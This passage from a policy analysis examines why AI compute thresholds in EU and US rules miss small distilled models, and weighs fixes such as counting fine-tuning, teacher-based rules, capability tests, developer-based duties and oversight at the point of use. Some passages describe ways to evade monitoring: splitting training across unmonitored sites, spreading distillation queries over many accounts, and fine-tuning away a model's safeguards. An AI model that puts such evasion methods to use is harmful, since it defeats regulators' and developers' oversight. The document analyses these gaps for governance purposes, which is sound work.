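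Existing laws mix these purposes. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparing a model with the most advanced ones, which suits finding the first model to reach a capability. The duty to notify the Commission within two weeks also suits that purpose, since even a four-month lead over imitators leaves time to act. But the EU also requires developers to reduce the risks from their models, which protects people less once a model outside the rules offers the same help. Strict safeguards on GPT-5 would do little to stop an attacker who could download an equivalent. A threshold therefore still gives regulators most of the same information when imitators catch up later, although the safety measures attached to it become less effective.

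Some proposals rely on compute thresholds far more heavily than any current law does. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares proposed international agreements, distinguishes thresholds that trigger licensing or monitoring from strict thresholds, above which training is forbidden. Four of the proposals include strict thresholds, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest would have forbidden training DeepSeek-V3.

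According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), such a ban would work only if advanced models still required large clusters of chips that a government can monitor, and if every model that a developer could train below the threshold were harmless. Under a ban, a late imitator is as serious as an early one, because the aim is to prevent anyone from having a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A tenfold safety margin would last about two years at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest. Barnett concludes that governments would also have to restrict research for a ban to hold for more than a few months.

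The evidence on small models is therefore strong evidence against a permanent ban based on a fixed amount of compute, and against any claim that models below the threshold are safe. It is much weaker evidence against a threshold meant only to catch new abilities when they first appear.

### How a threshold could miss the first model

Compute thresholds fail to give early warning if a new ability first appears in a model below the threshold. The most immediate way this could happen is that leading developers may need less compute than lawmakers expected, which has little to do with small models. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its frontier models had taken no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and many had taken considerably less. One commenter points out that the statement covers "most of the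 Claude models we released this year", so the largest may have taken more.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a much higher figure from Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who associates leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Both figures could be right if Sacks means only the very largest models. But Anthropic's statement includes models that "have pushed the frontier of capabilities", so a model could be the first to do something dangerous and still be below California's threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would be more likely to cover such a model.

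Specialised models such as Evo 2 are already an exception. They need little compute, so a threshold set for general-purpose models gives no warning of abilities that appear first in specialised models. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and would leave part of the problem to other laws.

A small developer could also discover a much more efficient method and keep it secret. The gradual trends in released models don't rule this out, since they mostly reflect methods that many developers have adopted. For now, the leading companies have more researchers and more compute for experiments, and they can apply an efficient method at a larger scale. But if a company without those advantages got ahead, the new ability would first appear in a model below the compute threshold.

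Developers might hide a large run by splitting it up. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulated training across many sites, each too small to be monitored under one of the proposed agreements. It found that 101 sites could match the training compute of GPT-4 and that 625 could match Llama 3.1 405B. Even over ordinary internet connections, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP this way costs only about three times as much as at a single site. Transformer calls secret training very unlikely, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, though, a distributed run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost only about $21 million. Transformer's argument is more convincing for companies that sell their models openly than for a government or a criminal group.

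Users with large inference budgets could find an ability that the developer never saw. Suppose a developer tests a model below the threshold with ordinary settings and releases its parameters, and someone then runs it on one problem with 10,000 times the inference compute. If Ord's rule held for that problem, the user would get the performance of a model that no one had yet released or tested. Leading developers can also scale up inference on their larger models, which should usually put them ahead, but only if they try the same problem.

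Finally, tests can miss a dangerous ability even in a model that the threshold correctly flags. InstructGPT and the reasoning models both showed that a base model may have abilities it rarely uses until someone tunes it. A developer that tests only the version it plans to sell could report that a model is safe shortly before an outsider brings out the dangerous ability with a little more training. Heim and Koessler therefore want evaluations to include fine-tuning and other improvements, to measure as much as possible of what the pretrained model can do.

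## Proposed repairs and alternatives to the thresholds

The company in the earlier example trains a 14-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on text bought from another company's frontier model. Pretraining took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the student and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for the teacher, while the fine-tuning added only 3.6 × 10²⁰. A repair would have to handle a version of this example in which the student matches its teacher at something dangerous, though no published test shows a small distilled model doing this.

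A good repair would cover this student without covering hundreds of harmless models, and would rely on figures a regulator can get. The table shows how the main compute-based proposals would treat the student if the EU adopted them.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Covers the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Present EU rule | 10²⁵ | No |
| Count fine-tuning only above 15 percent of the original compute | 10²⁵ | No |
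| Lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold | 10²⁵, applied to the teacher | Yes |
| Raise the threshold | 10²⁶ | No |
| Set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run | 10²⁶, if the largest run is 10²⁷ | No |

### Counting fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model. They wrote this for Executive Order 14110, which left unclear how to treat fine-tuning. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from a second pretraining run labeled as fine-tuning. They didn't want regulators to track all fine-tuning, because it usually takes under 1 percent of pretraining compute and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified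 versions of Llama.

The 15 percent comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos take the random variation in test loss to be about 1 percent, so a fall of 2 percent is roughly the smallest that an observer can be 95 percent sure is real. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, a 2 percent fall requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

times the original compute. That is 14.4 percent more, which they round up to 15.

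The number is fairly uncertain. With the exponent of −0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same calculation gives 50 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos also apply the exponent of −0.15 to the whole loss, although it describes only the part that training can remove. If the removable part is an eighth of the total, a 2 percent fall in total loss is a 16 percent fall in that part, which requires 0.84^(−1/0.15), or about 3.2, times the original compute.

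Loss on general text is also the wrong measure for most of the relevant tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved results on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of pretraining compute. The student in the example used 0.03 percent.

Even when fine-tuning exceeds 15 percent, counting it changes little unless the model was already close to the threshold. A model would have to start at 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for an extra 15 percent to bring it to the American threshold of 10²⁶. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that counting such fine-tuning would extend that threshold to models developed with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but adding 15 percent to that gives only 1.7 × 10²⁵.

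In the EU, the rule would lower the compute total, because all fine-tuning by the developer already counts. The 15 percent figure might be more useful there as a limit for outsiders who modify another company's model. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used about a quarter as much compute as its pretraining. An outsider who trained another company's base model in the same proportion would exceed a 15 percent limit but not the Commission's current limit of one-third.

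### Allowing for the teacher

For distillation and other ways of reusing a model, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators account for a compute saving of up to tenfold. They base this on a mixed collection of results.

| Case | What the comparison measured | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT and its teacher | Size | 1.7 times |
| Students in a study called MiniLLM | Compute for equal performance | 2.5 times |
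| TinyBERT and its teacher | Size | 7.5 times |
| Agents that learned from expert agents | Training steps for equal performance | 9.6 times |
| Orca and ChatGPT | Training compute | 10 times |
| Agents built on earlier agents | Compute for equal performance | 10 to 15 times |
| MiniMA, distilled from Llama 2 7B | Training compute | 50 times |

Only three of these rows hold performance constant, and two of those concern agents trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. A student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters may not have kept all the teacher's abilities. The Orca figure is also uncertain, since Davidson and colleagues put the ratio anywhere from 4 to 24. Ten is a reasonable guess, but the range is wide, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most such estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings.

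Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to account for the saving in law. One is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. That narrowly covers the student in the example. If the company had used 10 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, pretraining would have taken no more compute than phi-4's, and the student would have fallen below the threshold. At the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with fewer than 20 above 10²⁵, so the extra work for regulators looked manageable. But they note that distillation is cheap enough that the number could grow quickly.

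Their other rule would cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute or whether the company released the teacher. This rule doesn't depend on the tenfold estimate, and it closes the loophole in which a company keeps a large teacher private and sells only the student.

The rule's weakness is that a teacher's compute is a poor guide to what the student learned, which leads to false alarms. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the rule would have covered Orca, and possibly Zephyr, which learned from GPT-4's ratings. It would also have covered phi-4, which trailed its teacher by 36 points on obscure facts. Yet it would have missed DeepSeek-R1's students, some of the most successful distilled models, because R1 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

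The developer of a student may not know a closed teacher's compute either. A regulator could publish a list of models above the threshold, so that developers only had to report which models their students had learned from. That would work for text a company buys or generates, but not for web text of unknown origin. New York's abandoned clause was narrower, but its $5 million minimum would probably have exempted this student.

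Pistillo and Villalobos would count heavy inference too. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could reach the EU threshold if someone used 1,000 times the usual compute on each request. Users can do this with any model, so a regulator who counted the inference compute they might use would in effect have a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might be.

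### Raising, lowering or indexing the threshold

In the study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. They think compute works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10²⁵ covers too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Evaluating those models leaves skilled staff less time to evaluate frontier models.

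They also want a review twice a year. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold annually, so it roughly doubles every six months, and a threshold set today has to allow for that growth. Each review would examine how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising. A permanent body of experts would follow developments between reviews.

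The case for lowering the threshold rests on efficiency gains. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP then would take 3.7 × 10²³ three years later. At Epoch AI's sixfold rate, it would take 4.6 × 10²², which is below the Commission's cutoff for calling a model general-purpose. Lowering the threshold to keep up would cover our student model, but also hundreds of others, most of them ordinary by current standards. Erben and colleagues therefore treat lowering it as a last resort and would rather use other rules to deal with copies that need less compute.

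They say their approach would fail if developers stopped enlarging their base models and kept improving them through later training that used little compute, because capabilities could then rise while total compute stayed almost the same. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because it would cover many more models without identifying the best ones. In 2025 they saw no sign of this development. Reasoning training has since moved some way in that direction, though the compute it uses has also been growing.

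The dispute over where to set the threshold depends partly on how many models each option would cover. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that developers would spend on training models for release, and divided that share among runs of different sizes. They used a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a 3.4-fold forecast and a 6.3-fold historical rate, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. The table shows their results.

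| Threshold | Median forecast | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 |

Kumar and Manning project that the relative threshold will cover a steady number of models because they assume that developers will keep dividing their compute between large and small runs as they did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 percent of that compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest. If every run grows fourfold, so does the threshold, and the same number of models lies above it.

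These forecasts are rough. The database behind them includes only notable models, so it probably undercounts, especially well below the frontier. On the other hand, some of the models will never reach the European market. Erben and colleagues' forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP is even less certain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models between August 2025 and August 2026.

The difference matters to a small regulator. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's model evaluation unit has 36 staff. With 15 new models a year, the unit would have more than two people per model. With 165 models in total, each person would have four or five, though many of those models would be old by 2028.

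Indexing therefore reduces false alarms, but it makes the problem of small students worse. If the largest run took 10²⁷ FLOP, a relative threshold would be 10²⁶ FLOP, about 80 times the compute of the student in the example. It would probably also miss most of Anthropic's frontier models, given the company's statement about their compute. Erben and colleagues add that developers would struggle to plan around a moving threshold, and that a leading company could shift it by choosing what to disclose.

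The Commission has moved slowly. In August 2025 it planned to brief EU countries the next month on updating the threshold, according to Bertuzzi. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February 2026 that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had made no commitment by April, and in December 2026 the threshold is still 10²⁵.

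The same note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. That work may matter more than the threshold for small student models. Neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ covers them, so the EU can apply its systemic-risk rules to them only by designating them under those criteria.

In the United States, compute was still the proposed trigger in 2026. EconoTimes reported that David Sacks had warned that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could raise costs. That threshold would cover many more large models than California's, but it would still be about eight times too high to cover the student model in the example.

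### Testing for capability

A more direct approach is to regulate models according to what they can do. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 that would have covered models trained with enough compute that a developer could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP. Performance would have been compared on common benchmarks. The final bill, which the governor vetoed, dropped this language.

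That rule would have accounted for efficiency gains, because it could have covered a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP if the model performed well enough. But no known model had passed 10²⁶ by the end of 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with one that didn't exist. The standard was also fixed in 2024, so the rule would have covered more and more models as that level of performance became common.

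The EU's power to designate models already includes a capability trigger. The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. These criteria suit student models, which have tended to match their teachers on contest problems but fall behind on longer tasks. A student that also kept up on long tasks would deserve attention. The Commission can now also evaluate models itself, even before release, as Stan reports, so it needn't rely on the developer's own results.

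Which models a rule flags wrongly depends largely on the test it uses. A rule based on chat ratings would flag models like the SimPO version of Gemma, which won more votes without becoming more capable. A rule based on contest mathematics would flag many of DeepSeek's distilled models. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant, but they cost more, and even a fairly accurate one produces many false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose 5 models out of 200 are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the rest. It will flag about 24 models, of which only four or five are dangerous.

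Erben and colleagues suggest a method that takes much less work, since it needs only published test scores and a fitted trend. They would estimate a model's compute from its scores and investigate any model that does unusually well for the compute its developer reports. They intended this to catch developers who under-report, but it would also flag a strong student model, because its scores would be high for its compute. Models whose training data contained the test questions would be flagged too, though a quick retest on new questions could identify them. The method would miss a student that matched its teacher at one dangerous task and was ordinary at everything else.

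Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test cannot give notice before a model is trained. To catch our student, the law would also need to require reporting of strong results below the threshold, and the EU has no such requirement.

### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching duties to the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of to particular models. The trigger could be how much a company spends on AI research and development. California's revenue test is a partial version of this idea, but it applies only to developers that have already passed 10²⁶ operations.

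This approach avoids most of the accounting problems. If a company's duties cover everything it develops, it doesn't matter whether a student is a new model, who pays for the teacher's answers or how many operations a reward model took. The company would have to consider a teacher it never released as well as the student it sells. Accountants can also check annual spending, although companies may disagree over which spending counts as AI.

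Many of the best distilled models came from companies that such a rule would probably cover, including Microsoft (phi-4 and Orca), Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (the small Qwen3 models). The rule wouldn't have to require every test on every small model from a large company, so false alarms could be few if the company sensibly chose which models needed full testing. That would give the company a good deal of discretion, and a regulator would need to check its choices.

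Whether the rule covers our student depends only on who trained it. At Heim and Koessler's price, its pretraining would cost under a million dollars, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could afford. Most of the preference-tuning research came from groups of that size, including the universities that developed SimPO. The rule would also miss an outsider who fine-tunes a downloaded model for hacking. A developer-based rule therefore works best for finding new abilities at leading companies, where a compute threshold already works fairly well, and it does little about imitators.

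### Oversight at the point of use

Another option is to regulate how models are run. Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of doing this. Some monitor use, for example by checking who holds an account or counting a model's reasoning tokens. Some verify what a provider reports. Others intervene by filtering answers, limiting how many requests a customer can make or shutting a system down.

Ansari finds that major providers already sell or use the technology behind 15 of the 20. This includes token counts, so a regulator could learn about heavy inference that no training threshold would reveal. The rating means only that the technology exists, not that it would withstand someone determined to defeat it.

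Ansari considers 12 combinations of who the adversary is and how capable it is, and rates output filtering as adequate against only two of them, partly adequate against five and inadequate against five. None of the 20 mechanisms is rated adequate against a state that runs the model on its own systems. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven mechanisms, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

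If a large cloud provider hosts the student, these methods work regardless of how much compute its training took, and nobody has to decide whether it is a new model or identify its teacher. But a 14-billion-parameter model also fits on a gaming graphics card. Its owner can run it at home, where no provider can count tokens or refuse requests, and can remove any safeguards inside the model by fine-tuning it. This kind of oversight is therefore weakest for the models that compute thresholds miss, because small models are the easiest to run privately.

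False alarms could also affect more people, because monitoring every request affects every customer, while a training threshold affects a few dozen companies. Ansari notes that monitoring requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

### Protecting teachers

Governments and developers can also try to prevent unauthorised distillation. In 2026 leading laboratories reported that outsiders were distilling their models on a large scale. Governments began to treat this as a security problem as well as a breach of contract, and the crackdown that Ahmed described may already be slowing Chinese developers.

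Besides withholding its model's probabilities, a company can make distillation harder by showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. The summary omits much of what made DeepSeek's samples useful. The company can also check customers' identities and limit their requests, using the account controls that Ansari rates as ready.

Detection is difficult because a student doesn't need much text. DeepSeek's set had about 800,000 samples. Spread over 1,000 accounts for a month, that is about 27 requests a day from each, about as many as an ordinary customer might make. The company would have to notice that the accounts were working together. If it lowered its limits enough to stop each account individually, it would also block programmers and researchers who make hundreds of legitimate requests a day.

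These limits don't affect a company that distills its own model, or a developer that improves a small model through reinforcement learning without a teacher. They could work well against our student model, since they might prevent anyone from training it. Even if they only delayed it, a regulator who uses a threshold for early warning would have longer to act.

That delay lasts only until an equally good teacher is available for download. Anyone with the hardware can then generate as much text as they like, read the full reasoning and use the model's exact probabilities, including for on-policy distillation. The developer can't see this or withdraw the parameters, and a licence that forbids it is hard to enforce against someone who never publishes the student model. People who want to distil hacking skills can already use Kimi K3.1 Pro as the teacher, however well Anthropic guards Claude.
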